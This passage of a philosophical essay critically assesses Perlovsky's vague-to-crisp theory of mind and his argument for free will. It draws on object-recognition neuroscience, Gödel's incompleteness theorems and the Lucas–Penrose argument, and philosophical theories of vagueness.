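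Language also guides the slower hierarchy. Children see too many combinations of objects to learn from experience alone which ones matter, but a word signals that some combination is worth noticing. Perlovsky (2011), in *Language and Cognition Interaction Neural Mechanisms*, calls language a "teacher" for this reason. In the equations, some of the x and p values stand for words and others for things.

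The four-room example can show how much a word might help. Suppose that an adult says "office" only in the two furnished rooms, and that the child has already linked the word to model A, so that the word has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. A's fit to a furnished room is now 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324, and B's is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016. A's probability for a desk therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.95 in a single update, compared with 0.69 without the word.

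Perlovsky and Ilin compare the effect of language on abstract thought to the effect of open eyes on imagination. With your eyes open, it is hard to notice how vague your mental image of a cup is, because the real cup is so clear. They say language similarly "blinds" us to the vagueness of our abstract thoughts. Someone who can define "free will" in a neat sentence may mistake the clarity of the sentence for clarity in her idea of free will.

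This is a good description of something that happens often. Many people have discovered while explaining an idea that they did not understand it. It is less clear that this always happens with abstract ideas. A student who can define a prime number and work out whether 91 is one (it is 7 × 13) seems to have a clear idea as well as a clear sentence. We can find out whether someone's idea is vague by giving her cases to sort, but we can't tell from the idea's level in the hierarchy alone.

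Perlovsky sometimes makes the stronger claim that if a language lacks an idea, its speakers probably lack it too, and do not even notice the events it would describe. This is hard to reconcile with what he and Ilin say elsewhere, that a few people in rare moments understand something their culture has never put into words, and occasionally find words for it that others adopt. People do form new ideas, so the weaker claim that language makes abstract ideas much easier to learn is more plausible. Perlovsky says that experiments have yet to confirm many predictions of the dual hierarchy.

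## What experiments show about vague representations

In Perlovsky's model, perception starts with vague representations and ends with crisp ones. Perlovsky says that brain imaging has confirmed this, and he relies most on an experiment that the neuroscientist Moshe Bar and his colleagues published in 2006. He says it proved that the mind's models are initially vague. Bar's team measured how early the brain handles coarse visual information, but the experiment did not address whether people's memories of objects are vague.

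### A blurred first guess

On the traditional account of object recognition, signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex at the back of the head and then pass forward along the underside of the brain, through areas that respond to increasingly complex shapes. Bar proposed that a blurred version of the image also takes a faster route to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where it activates guesses about what the object might be. In his account, these guesses then reach the temporal cortex, so the slower and more detailed analysis there has fewer candidates to consider. If the guest glimpses a teapot across a dim room, the blur might suggest a teapot, a kettle or a watering can, and rule out a bicycle.

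In the first experiment, nine volunteers looked at line drawings of objects such as tools, furniture and animals. Each drawing appeared for 63 milliseconds, with patterned masks before and after it that made it hard to recognize. The same drawings came back up to five times, so people often failed to recognize an object at first and then succeeded on a later showing. The researchers compared brain activity during failures and successes using magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields and can time activity to the millisecond. Activity that distinguished success from failure peaked in the orbitofrontal cortex 50 milliseconds before it peaked in the temporal cortex.

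In the second experiment, people judged whether photographs showed everyday objects or abstract sculptures. Some photographs were intact. Others were blurred, which left only their low spatial frequencies (the broad patches of light and dark), or showed only their high spatial frequencies (the edges and fine lines). The same orbitofrontal area responded more strongly to the blurred photographs than to the ones with only fine detail, and it responded similarly to the blurred and intact ones. However, the signal in the brain scans seems to have been below its resting level in every condition, so the results are better evidence that the area distinguishes blur from detail than that blur excites it.

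The table combines the main timings from the two experiments.

| Time after the picture appeared | What Bar's team found |
|---|---|
| 80 ms | Activity in the visual and orbitofrontal areas begins to rise and fall in step |
| 115 ms | The orbitofrontal response differs most between blurred and finely detailed photographs |
| 130 ms | The left orbitofrontal response differs most between recognized and unrecognized drawings |
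| 180 ms | The same difference peaks in the right temporal cortex |
| 215 ms | The same difference peaks in the left temporal cortex |
| 250–300 ms | Activity in the temporal cortex is at its highest |

Bar's theory predicts this order, but Bar and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether activity in one area causes activity in another. They suggested that studies of people with brain damage would help. Anatomists had not yet found a direct connection in humans from the early visual areas to the front of the brain. The team predicted that people who lacked this route would still recognize objects, but more slowly. Orbitofrontal activity was lower when a drawing stayed on the screen for 198 milliseconds without masks and was easy to recognize.

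In Bar's theory, the blurred guess helps most when an object is hard to see. He points out that objects outside the laboratory are often badly lit or partly hidden. Perlovsky needs much more than this, because he thinks all perception goes from vague to crisp.

### Tests of the shortcut

A year later, Kveraga, Boshyan and Bar, in *Magnocellular Projections as the Trigger of Top-Down Facilitation in Recognition*, looked at which nerve cells might carry the blurred image. Magnocellular cells conduct signals quickly and respond to faint differences in brightness, but they do not convey color or fine detail. Parvocellular cells are slower but convey both. The researchers made faint gray line drawings, which mainly stimulate the fast cells, and line drawings in red and green of equal brightness, which mainly stimulate the slow cells. Twelve people in a brain scanner judged whether each object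 was bigger or smaller than a shoebox.

They took 905 milliseconds on average for the gray drawings and 1,010 for the colored ones, and were about equally accurate. The gray drawings also produced more orbitofrontal activity, and people with more of this activity had a larger speed advantage for those drawings. Yet eleven of the twelve said the colored drawings were easier to see. This somewhat supports Perlovsky's view that people are unaware of much of what happens when they recognize something.

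The researchers then compared six possible patterns of connection between a visual area, the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal cortex. In nine of the ten people with usable data, the best-fitting pattern had a one-way connection from the orbitofrontal cortex back to the temporal cortex, as Bar's theory predicts. The method cannot identify the nerve fibers involved. Kveraga and colleagues mention several possible routes, including one through the thalamus, deep in the brain.

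Brain scans alone cannot show that the orbitofrontal activity affects recognition. A better test is to change the activity and see whether recognition changes. In *Transcranial Stimulation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex Affects Decisions about Magnocellular Optimized Stimuli* (2017), Bognár, Csete and colleagues passed a weak current between the forehead and the crown of the head for 20 minutes. Their 48 participants did the shoebox task with blurred and finely detailed pictures before and after the stimulation. One group received current in the direction that usually makes the cells under the forehead electrode more active, another received it in the opposite direction, and a third received almost none.

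Accuracy on the blurred pictures rose from about 91 to 97 percent in the first group, fell from 92 to 90 percent in the second, and hardly changed in the third. Accuracy on the detailed pictures did not change significantly in any group. This is the best evidence so far that the front of the brain plays a causal role in recognizing blurred objects. But the direction of the current did not affect how fast people responded, which is odd if the shortcut exists to save time. Bognár and colleagues point out that the electrodes would have had the opposite effect on the motor cortex, which could have hidden a change in speed. They also do not rule out that fast, coarse information speeds up recognition by traveling along the ordinary route.

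Experiments have given different results on whether people recognize blurred pictures faster than detailed ones. In Bognár's experiment, blurred pictures were faster to recognize, at 0.90 seconds against 0.98. In Bar's second experiment they were slower, at 723 milliseconds against 668, and people judged only 71 percent of them correctly, compared with 90 percent of the detailed ones. These results may be compatible, since the tasks and pictures differed, but they suggest that a blurred image is often not much use by itself.

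Some evidence also comes from brain damage, though it concerns hearing. *Altered hierarchical auditory predictive processing after lesions to the orbitofrontal cortex* compared 12 patients with orbitofrontal damage to 14 healthy people as they listened for tones that broke a pattern. The patients' brains responded more weakly to some of the unexpected tones, an effect not found in patients with damage only to the side of the frontal lobe. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to matter for prediction in general. A similar study with blurred pictures would test Bar's theory more directly.

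### Coarse before fine

The newest work gives good evidence that the brain handles coarse information before fine detail, but little evidence that the coarse information goes through the orbitofrontal cortex. In *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025) recorded from 266 neurons in the temporal cortex of two monkeys. They showed the monkeys pictures filtered into five bands, from very coarse to very fine. To separate coarseness from shape, they also used scrambled pictures in which no object was visible.

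A computer program could identify the coarsest band from the neurons' responses to the scrambled pictures about 85 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the finest after about 97. Between 70 and 170 milliseconds, around 40 percent of the neurons with a clear preference responded most to the coarsest band and 16 percent to the finest. Over the next 100 milliseconds, the share that responded most to the finest band rose to 47 percent.

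Toosi and colleagues mention Bar's shortcut as a possible explanation of how coarse information is useful, but they did not record from the front of the brain. They also note that other researchers have found the same order in the primary visual cortex, one of the first areas to receive signals from the eyes. The temporal cortex may inherit its early preference for coarse information from such areas, in which case no detour through the frontal lobe is needed to explain it.

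About 6 percent of the neurons, however, preferred fine detail from the start, and this group carried the most information about whether a picture showed a face. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* reports that, to recognize objects in general, people depend most on detail of about 14 light-and-dark cycles across the image, which falls in the middle band of Toosi's five.

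Other recent work supports the more general idea that knowledge affects recognition from the top down. Gu, Krugliak and Clarke (2025), in *Neural oscillations and top-down connectivity are modulated by object-scene congruency*, showed 28 people a scene and then, after a pause, an object that either belonged in such a scene or did not. People recognized the object slightly faster if it belonged, in 606 milliseconds instead of 627. If it did not belong, the frontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobe had more influence on areas further back. But the objects were not blurred, and the frontal area in the researchers' model was the inferior frontal gyrus, which they chose for its role in handling meaning. The result fits Perlovsky's view that perception combines signals from the eyes with signals from memory, which is also part of many other theories of vision.

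### Blurred images and vague memories

The main difficulty for Perlovsky is that the blur in these experiments was in the picture or in the signals from the eyes, whereas his theory requires the *stored* representation to be vague. A police officer comparing a blurred security-camera photograph with a drawer of sharp passport photographs can quickly rule out most of them and keep five for a closer look. Her first guess is vague because it fits five people, but every photograph in the drawer is sharp. Bar's results would look the same if human memory worked like this.

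Perlovsky has a separate argument for vague memories. An object never looks exactly the same twice, because the angle, lighting and surroundings change, so a sharp memory of how it once looked would not match how it looks now. Vague memories are one solution to this real problem, but there are others. The brain might store many sharp views of a teapot, or a detailed model of its shape that it can adjust to a new angle. It might also store only the features that stay the same from every angle, which could be definite.

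One passage in Bar's paper gives Perlovsky some support. Recordings from monkeys suggest that neurons in the frontal cortex carry information about an object's category but little about its individual appearance, and Bar's team took this as a sign that representations there are coarser. However, a coarse representation, like an abstract concept, can fit many things without being vague.

*Learning in brain and machine* also credits Bar's team with showing that the vague states and the whole process that sharpens them are unconscious. The participants reported how well they could identify each drawing, which is related to awareness, but someone can consciously see a shape without knowing what it is. People who take off their glasses are conscious of a blurred room. Perlovsky could reply that this experience is crisp in his sense, because he says the final representation is only as crisp as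 the image from the eyes. But if a representation of a blur can be crisp, experiments with blurred pictures are poor evidence that representations start out vague.

Perlovsky's papers give different figures for how long the process takes. In 2010 he wrote that it takes about 160 milliseconds to perceive an object crisply and consciously. He gave a figure of about 500 milliseconds in 2013 and about 150 in 2016, citing Bar's experiment both times. Bar's team did not measure any of these durations. They did mention earlier studies that linked the conscious completion of recognition to a peak of activity at 250 to 300 milliseconds, when activity in their own participants' temporal cortex was also highest. If that link is right, Perlovsky's 2010 and 2016 figures are too short and his 2013 figure is too long.

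Bar's team added that their study was not designed to find the moment of recognition, and that successful recognition is associated more with a gradual increase in activity than with a sudden jump. A gradual increase fits Perlovsky's theory, but more activity in an area does not necessarily mean that a representation there is becoming more precise. To test that, researchers could track the pattern of activity for one object over time and see whether it first resembles the patterns for many objects and later the pattern for only one.

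Experiments on context come closer to such a test, and they do not fit his account very well. *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* describes studies in which people saw degraded pictures of objects that were hard to recognize alone but easy to recognize in their usual surroundings. From about 300 milliseconds, the surroundings made the brain's response to a degraded object more like its response to a clear picture of it. In Perlovsky's account, clear signals from the eyes sharpen a vague memory. In these studies the signals were poor, and people's knowledge of the surroundings seems to have compensated.

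### Pictures in the mind

Perlovsky's other evidence is the closed-eyes demonstration, in which an imagined object is less clear than a seen one. In 2010 he called this a "crude" verification of his theory. By 2016 he called it a simple experiment that can prove mental models are vague.

For most people the observation is correct, but people differ widely in how clearly they imagine things. In 1880 Francis Galton published the replies he received when he asked people to picture their breakfast table. Some said the image was as clear as the real scene, and others said they had no image at all. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues coined the term "aphantasia" for the lifelong absence of mental images. Estimates of how common it is range from about one to four percent, depending on how strictly it is defined.

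There is physical evidence that people's mental imagery differs, not just the words they use to describe it. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright. In 2022 Lachlan Kay and his colleagues found that this does not happen in people with aphantasia, although their pupils react normally to bright things they see.

The clearness of an imagined teapot does not seem to show how crisp the memory of it is. If it did, people with aphantasia would have an extremely vague memory of teapots, or none, yet they can recognize a teapot without difficulty and say where the spout is. People whose mental images are as clear as sight would have crisp memories, and by Perlovsky's argument they should have trouble recognizing a teapot from a new angle, but there is no sign that they do.

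More likely, memories can contain detail that people can't picture. In 2008 Timothy Brady and his colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. Afterwards, people saw pairs of pictures showing the same object in two slightly different states or positions, and had to pick the one they had seen before. They were right almost nine times out of ten, though few of them could have pictured all 2,500 objects clearly. So when people can't picture a detail, we learn something about their imagination but little about what is in their memory.

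### The upper levels

All of these experiments concern the lower part of Perlovsky's hierarchy, where people recognize objects and scenes. There is much less evidence about the upper part, where he places free will. At the end of his 2010 paper, he lists many of his claims about these upper levels as predictions for future experiments to test, including that representations become vaguer toward the top and that abstract ideas become crisp in language before they do in cognition.

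He says some of these ideas have received partial support but doesn't say which. The support he cites in 2016 for the dual hierarchy is an experiment by Anna Franklin and her colleagues on how people perceive color categories. The categories had a stronger effect in the right half of the brain in infants, but in adults the effect was stronger in the left half, which usually handles more language processing. This suggests that learning words changes how the brain handles categories. But color is at the bottom of his hierarchy, and the experiment did not measure vagueness.

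Perlovsky's theory links the feeling of beauty to representations of life's meaning and purpose, which he places at the top of the mind's hierarchy. He says his experiments with Félix Schoeller, on the chills people sometimes get from art or stories, have confirmed this link. Even if they have, the link does not show that ideas about the meaning of life are vaguer or less conscious than ideas about chairs.

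The prediction that matters most for free will is that representations become vaguer toward the top, and it would not be very hard to test. Researchers could ask people to sort clear and doubtful cases of chairs, offices, universities and just decisions, and ask them again a month later. If Perlovsky is right, people should disagree more with one another and with their own earlier answers about higher concepts. The researchers would have to choose the doubtful cases fairly and include abstract concepts with exact definitions, such as prime numbers. Perlovsky reports no such test in either paper.

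## Do Gödel's theorems discredit logical arguments about the mind?

Gödel's theorems do not justify ignoring a proof like van Inwagen's, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, if we can't find anything wrong with its premises. Perlovsky also has a mathematical argument, independent of brain scans, that might suggest otherwise. Perlovsky says that the case for reducing decisions to physics consists of logical arguments, and that in the 1930s the logician Kurt Gödel discovered "fundamental deficiencies of logic".

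### What Gödel proved

The theorems are about formal systems. A formal system has axioms and rules of inference, and a machine could check whether any given series of formulas is a proof in it. The system is consistent if no statement is provable along with its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the two theorems, which Gödel published in 1931, roughly like this:

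- In any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, some statements are neither provable nor disprovable.
- In any such system, the consistency of the system itself is not provable.

Only seven axioms, about zero, moving to the next number, addition and multiplication, provide enough arithmetic for the first theorem. The usual proofs of the second theorem need slightly more.

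Gödel gave a number to every formula and every series of formulas, so that "this series is a proof of that formula" becomes a statement about two numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true if and only if G has no proof in the system. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose that G had a proof. A machine could check it by calculation, and the system includes enough arithmetic to reproduce the calculation. "G has a proof" would then be provable too. But that amounts to the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent.
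2. Therefore, if the system is consistent, G has no proof, and so G is true.
3. Suppose instead that the negation of G had a proof. Then "G has a proof" would be provable although it is false. Gödel ruled this out with an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

The second theorem follows quickly. One can repeat the first two steps inside the system, so "if the system is consistent, then G" is provable. If the system's consistency were also provable, G would be too, but G isn't provable.

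Some useful theories contain too little arithmetic for the theorems to apply. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is Euclidean geometry. Where the theorems do apply, a statement unprovable in one system is provable in others. We can add G as a new axiom, for example, though the enlarged system will have an unprovable sentence of its own.

### Incomplete but not inconsistent

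Perlovsky describes Gödel's result very differently, saying in the 2010 *Physics of the mind* that Gödel proved formal logic to be "inconsistent, self-contradictory". Perlovsky and Ilin write that logic turned out to be "basically flawed". In *Scientific Understanding and Mathematical Modeling of Emotions of the Spiritually Sublime* (2010), Perlovsky adds that logic is not the foundation of cognition, because the mind resolves its contradictions one way or another and logic cannot.

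Gödel's theorems describe what follows if a system is consistent. They don't show that any system is inconsistent. The first theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems, which are complete because every statement is provable in them. The second theorem implies only that we cannot prove a consistent system's consistency from within the system. Such a proof would not be very reassuring, since an inconsistent system would also contain a proof of its own consistency. We can often establish consistency in other ways. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, calls the evidence for the consistency of elementary arithmetic overwhelming.

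Perlovsky is even further from the truth if he means logic itself rather than arithmetic. The rules for words like "not", "if", "all" and "some" make up first-order logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, the main theorem of Gödel's 1929 dissertation was that first-order logic is complete, meaning that every statement true under all interpretations has a proof. Logicians can also prove by simple methods that first-order logic is consistent.

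Even if Perlovsky means only that some statements are unprovable, as he more accurately puts it in *Learning in brain and machine*, this would not undermine the Consequence Argument. The existence of unprovable statements doesn't cast doubt on the proofs we have, and van Inwagen's steps use no arithmetic.

Physics uses arithmetic, so there may be facts about the future that nobody could prove from the laws and the present state. But the argument from atoms requires that the laws and the past fix what people do, not that anyone can derive it. In Conway's Game of Life, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one pattern will ever lead to another, yet the starting pattern and the rule for each square fix every later state of the grid.

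### A very large number of combinations

Perlovsky's other, more original use of Gödel concerns finite systems such as brains and computers. He thinks that in these systems Gödel's result appears as combinatorial explosion, in which the number of combinations grows so fast with the size of a problem that no computer could check them all. *Learning in brain and machine* begins with a program that recognizes one object that always looks the same. The program compares a stored image with a new one, so the work is roughly proportional to the number of pixels. But real objects look different from different angles and distances, and they appear among other objects. A program that treated every possible arrangement as a separate logical statement would have far too many statements to check. For 100 pixels, Perlovsky gives the number of combinations as 100¹⁰⁰, which he compares to the number of interactions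 between all the elementary particles in the life of the universe.

The paper connects this with Gödel by counting sequences of zeros and ones. It says that Gödel had to consider infinite sequences, which outnumber the whole numbers. There are only 2ᴺ sequences of a finite length N, or about 10⁹⁰ for N = 300. The paper mistakenly gives this number as about 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, which would require sequences about 665 digits long. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, since nobody could check 10⁹⁰ statements either.

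More importantly, the paper concedes that Gödel's proof of unprovable statements "would not stand" for a finite system. Combinatorial complexity and Gödel's incompleteness are then only similar, in that both involve many more combinations than things to combine. Yet three years later, Perlovsky wrote that the two had been shown to be equivalent in finite systems.

Even the similarity is doubtful. The statements of a formal system are finite strings of symbols, so Gödel could number them with whole numbers and did not need a larger infinity. Arithmetic is incomplete because addition and multiplication together let us construct a sentence like G, not because it has infinitely many statements. Arithmetic with only addition also has infinitely many statements, but an algorithm can decide every one of them.

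An algorithm does not necessarily have to examine every combination, even when the number of combinations is huge. A hundred numbered cards can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, but anyone can sort them with fewer than 5,000 comparisons by picking up one card at a time and putting it in the right place among the cards already in hand. For some problems, nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, but we cannot identify these problems just by counting combinations.

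Dynamic logic also avoids the search. Perlovsky and Ilin say that the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of signals. The ordinary algebra that worked for the four rooms explains this, though they think the reason is that dynamic logic is not a logic of static statements.

They also blame logic for the difficulties of neural networks, because every training example amounts to a logical statement such as "this is a chair". But in their own simulation of learning to recognize situations, each input was a list of ones and zeros, where a one meant that a certain object was present. If such statements led to combinatorial explosion, dynamic logic would have the same problem.

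In 2012, Perlovsky and Ilin wrote that even the latest neural networks often needed a combinatorially large number of training examples. But that same year, a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin at ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify objects in photographs. It had learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs, far fewer than the number of possible combinations.

### Can people see what machines cannot prove?

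The best-known argument from Gödel's theorems to a conclusion about the mind does not assume that logic is flawed. The philosopher J. R. Lucas put it forward in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a person's mathematical ability is the same as that of some machine, and that what the machine can prove makes up a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic.
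2. By Gödel's first theorem, the system has a sentence G that the machine cannot prove.
3. The person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine we choose.

The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that the third step assumes without justification that the person knows the system is consistent, which they must know to conclude that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement as well.

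People are not very good at knowing whether a formal system is consistent. Raatikainen lists six distinguished logicians, including Gottlob Frege and Alonzo Church, who proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. In 1940 W. V. Quine ended a book with a proof of Gödel's theorem for his own new system. Rosser later showed that the system was inconsistent, so its sentence G was false, though it may have seemed true to Quine's readers.

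Storrs McCall tried to avoid assuming that the system is consistent. Either it is consistent, and the Gödel sentence G is true but unprovable, or it is inconsistent, and G is provable but false. Truth and provability differ in both cases, and McCall thought that people can see this but machines can't. Raatikainen answers that even a simple formal system with elementary arithmetic can prove that one of these two cases holds.

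Nayakar and Srikanth (2014), in *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will*, defend Lucas and Penrose with a thought experiment. Each person in a large crowd tosses a coin, and those who get heads assume that human reasoning is consistent. If it is, about half the crowd will correctly conclude that G is true and so outdo the machine. But a machine could also toss a coin and make the same assumption, and a lucky guess would not be knowledge in either case.

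In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no humanly conceivable proof could settle. He preferred the first option but acknowledged that his theorems are consistent with the second.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, that would not show that anyone is free. A process could be too complex for any computer to reproduce and yet be deterministic, and the Consequence Argument would still apply to it.

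Penrose concluded that thinking is not computable and that explaining it will require a new physics of quantum gravity. Perlovsky and Ilin hold instead that the mind can be computable even if logic is not, and *Learning in brain and machine* says that dynamic logic is computable. Their position is more modest than Penrose's and needs no new physics. But it also means that Perlovsky cannot rely on the Lucas–Penrose argument, which the same paper uses as a reason to think that the mind is not a logical system. If that argument were sound, it would rule out every computable model of a mathematician's mind, including one based on dynamic logic.

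### An endless hierarchy of laws

Nayakar and Srikanth model their theory of free will partly on Gödel's work. They accept that neither determinism nor chance can give people free will, and propose a third kind of cause. In their theory, someone acts freely when her will makes her deviate from what physical law alone would have produced. But if a higher law determines her will, she is no freer than before. So she must be able to deviate from that law too, because of something at a third level, and so on without end. This resembles how every enlarged formal system has a new unprovable sentence.

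Hashim and Srikanth (2015), in *The concept of free will as an infinite metatheoretic recursion*, use the example of Alice, who is inclined to give Bob a gift. Her inclination comes from a wish to help him, which in turn comes from a wish for good things to happen to people she likes.

The theory would require the physical laws in some region of the brain to leave the outcome open for a short time during each willed choice, so that the will could change the probabilities. Hashim and Srikanth say that energy might not be conserved. When a mouse decides to move a whisker, for instance, the first change of voltage in a nerve cell might involve energy that came from no physical source. A person would also have to complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Since the brain is finite, the higher levels could have no physical counterpart in it.

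Hashim and Srikanth suggest testing the theory by comparing the statistics of deliberate and casual choices. As they admit, concentrating on a choice might itself change the probabilities, so a difference would be weak evidence for the theory. Looking for missing energy in nerve cells would be a better test, but nobody has observed any.

An endless hierarchy of wills also does not seem to help. In Hashim and Srikanth's equations, the whole series starts from a preference "at infinity", and the theory does not explain how the person could have chosen that preference.

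They also argue that no computer could predict every free choice, because a free agent who saw the prediction could do the opposite. But a lamp wired to do the opposite of whatever the computer predicts would also defeat the prediction, and it would not be free.

### Logic as a mechanism and as a standard

Perlovsky could be wrong about Gödel and still be right that people do not think by logical deduction. Some famous logicians believed that they do. Perlovsky and Ilin quote David Hilbert's claim that his theory of proofs would record the rules by which "our thinking actually proceeds". This was not a very good guess about psychology, and dynamic logic may well be a better one.

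Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, distinguished between two kinds of laws. Psychologists look for laws that describe how people think, well or badly. Logicians look for what Frege called laws of truth, which determine what follows from what. If everyone made the same mistake in reasoning, psychologists could state this as a law of thought, but it would still be a mistake. Similarly, a waiter adding up a bill may remember some sums and guess others. Nothing in his brain has to work like the textbook method, but arithmetic still determines whether his total is right.

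Perlovsky overlooks this distinction when he concludes that logical arguments about reducibility are wrong because logic "is not a fundamental mechanism of the mind". Hurricanes do not work by logic either, but meteorologists can still reason logically about them. Vague and unconscious processes may have produced the guest's choice of tea from beginning to end, but that does not affect whether van Inwagen's conclusion follows from his premises.

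Perlovsky's account of Aristotle supports the distinction. In the 2010 *Physics of the mind*, Perlovsky says that Aristotle regarded logic as a tool for expressing decisions already made, and that logic can draw deductions from first principles but cannot supply them. On this account, logic can still be used to check whether "nobody has free will" follows from certain premises. Perlovsky himself uses logic to draw a conclusion from premises about Gödel and the brain, so if logical arguments about the mind carried no weight, his argument would fail too.

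*Learning in brain and machine* admits that a computer running dynamic logic uses logical operations, but says these are on a different level from human thinking, just as a computer can store the text of the article and process it logically without understanding it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a process made of logical steps must look logical at every level. But it also means that dynamic logic does not replace logic as a standard. For example, we would check the proof that dynamic logic converges in the same way as any other mathematical proof.

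Perlovsky is right that we cannot use logic to determine whether the premises are true. Physicists have to find out whether the laws are deterministic. But Gödel's theorems don't show that classical logic, which treats every statement as either true or false, is the wrong standard for statements with vague terms such as "free". The theorems also apply to systems that use intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is one or the other. The case against classical logic would have to rest on the vagueness of the terms.

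## Does vagueness make free will irreducible?

Perlovsky's reply to the argument from atoms is that the idea of free will rests on so many layers of vague representations that it is "far removed" from the laws that govern molecules. From this, Perlovsky infers that logical arguments about reducibility are "plainly wrong".

As it stands, this doesn't follow. We can learn something about people from the vagueness of their concepts, but not much about the things those concepts stand for. For example, nobody can see a molecule with the naked eye, and most people learn the word long before they understand it, so by Perlovsky's criteria the concept of a molecule should be high in the hierarchy. But molecules themselves are not far removed from molecular laws. Similarly, free will is a capacity, and the concept of free will is an idea about that capacity. People can have a capacity, such as digestion,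 even if their idea of it is vague.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Perlovsky's paper. The closest debate is about a book by Ray Tallis, who argues that people escape determinism through intentionality, the ability of thoughts to be about things. He says it gives them a "virtual distance" from the laws of nature. Clark (2022), in *Jail Break*, answers that our abilities to consider possibilities and decide among them supervene on generally reliable neural processes. This reply works equally well against Perlovsky, because a mental process many levels above the molecules can still depend on them.

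Perlovsky's papers also suggest four better arguments: that no sharp set of molecular states matches a vague concept, that classical logic cannot deal with the question of free will, that reductionists have no predictive model, and that free will exists as a cultural concept. We need to know what vagueness is to judge whether it can block a reduction or put a question beyond logic.

### Three theories of baldness

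A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of baldness. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but for some men in between, even an exact count of their hairs would not settle whether they are bald.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* warns that people cause confusion by also using "vague" to mean "unusually general". "Thirty-something" is general because it covers ten ages, but it has sharp boundaries, which "thirtyish" lacks. Perlovsky often seems to mean generality. *Self-Organization in the Nervous System*, an editorial that summarizes his research program, explains his "vague" as "lacking detail" and his "crisp" as "rich in detail". If that is all he means, his point is that one concept fits many different physical states, which is the same as multiple realizability, so his argument is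 new only if it depends on borderline cases.

Borderline cases lead to a paradox that is usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus, a contemporary of Aristotle:

1. A man with no hairs on his head is bald.
2. If a man with n hairs is bald, so is a man with n + 1 hairs.
3. Therefore, a man with 500,000 hairs is bald.

Both premises look true, but applying the second 500,000 times leads to a false conclusion. There are three main theories of what has gone wrong.

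According to **supervaluationism**, "bald" is vague because speakers have never decided exactly what it means. We could make it precise by drawing the line at 10,000 hairs, or at 9,999, and many such sharpenings fit the way we use the word. A statement is true if it is true under every acceptable sharpening, false if false under every one, and otherwise neither. "Picasso was bald" is true. If Jones is a borderline case, "Jones is bald" is neither true nor false, but "Jones is either bald or not bald" is still true, because it is true wherever we draw the line. The second premise of the paradox is false, because every sharpening has a line somewhere. Critics find it odd that "some number marks the boundary" can be true when it isn't true of any particular number that it marks the boundary.

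Another approach lets truth come in **degrees**, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose that "a man with n hairs is bald" loses 0.00001 of its truth with each extra hair, so that it is completely true of a man with none and completely false of a man with 100,000. On a popular rule, an "if … then" statement falls short of complete truth only by as much as its second half is less true than its first. Each step of the paradox is then 0.99999 true, which is why we accept it, but a hundred thousand tiny errors add up to a large one. However, the theory replaces vagueness with a strange precision, since it is hard to believe that Jones is bald to degree 0.6 and not 0.5999.

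**Epistemicism** is the view that there is a sharp line between people who are bald and people who aren't, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it is. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, thinks the line depends on how a great many people use the word "bald", in ways that are very hard to trace. He also argues that knowledge needs a margin for error. If a man is bald but would not be with one more hair, someone who judges him bald is right only by luck. Most people are astonished by the idea that one hair could make the difference, but Varzi mentions a 1999 experiment by Nicolao Bonini and his colleagues in which people answered questions about vague words as if they were unsure where the boundaries lay.

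### Can precise facts fix a vague one?

Suppose, as Varzi does, that baldness depends only on the number of hairs. Take two men with exactly 8,000 hairs each. If epistemicism is right, they are on the same side of the hidden line. If truth comes in degrees, both are bald to the same degree. If supervaluationism is right, any sharpening that makes one of them bald makes the other bald too. So on all three theories, the precise number of hairs fixes the vague facts about baldness.

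Philosophers who model vagueness formally usually assume this. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* quotes Williamson's description of such a model, in which the precise state of the world stays the same, down to the number of hairs on Jack's head, while "the vague facts" vary. These facts vary because our interpretation of the word "bald" varies. Under any one interpretation, Jack's hairs determine whether he is bald, so his baldness can't change while they stay the same.

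All this assumes that vagueness belongs to words and thoughts. Bertrand Russell argued in 1923 that it is a fallacy to attribute vagueness to things, and compared a vague representation to a photograph. A blurred photograph of the guest does not show that she has blurred edges. Perkins, in a dissertation on vagueness and the mind, also argues that no properties are vague. McGinn, in *Is the World Vague?*, holds instead that a great many properties of things are vague and that God made the world "blurry at the edges".

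Even if McGinn is right, two men with identical hair could be borderline bald to the same degree. Zimmerman (2020), in *Robinson’s Regress Argument from Vagueness to Dualism*, describes a similar picture, in which vaguer properties, such as being a mammal, supervene on exact ones, such as the mass and charge of an electron. Vagueness would threaten the claim that molecules fix what people do only if the molecular facts were vague too. Some people interpret quantum mechanics that way, but that would be a discovery about physics, and it would apply to ordinary objects as much as to minds.

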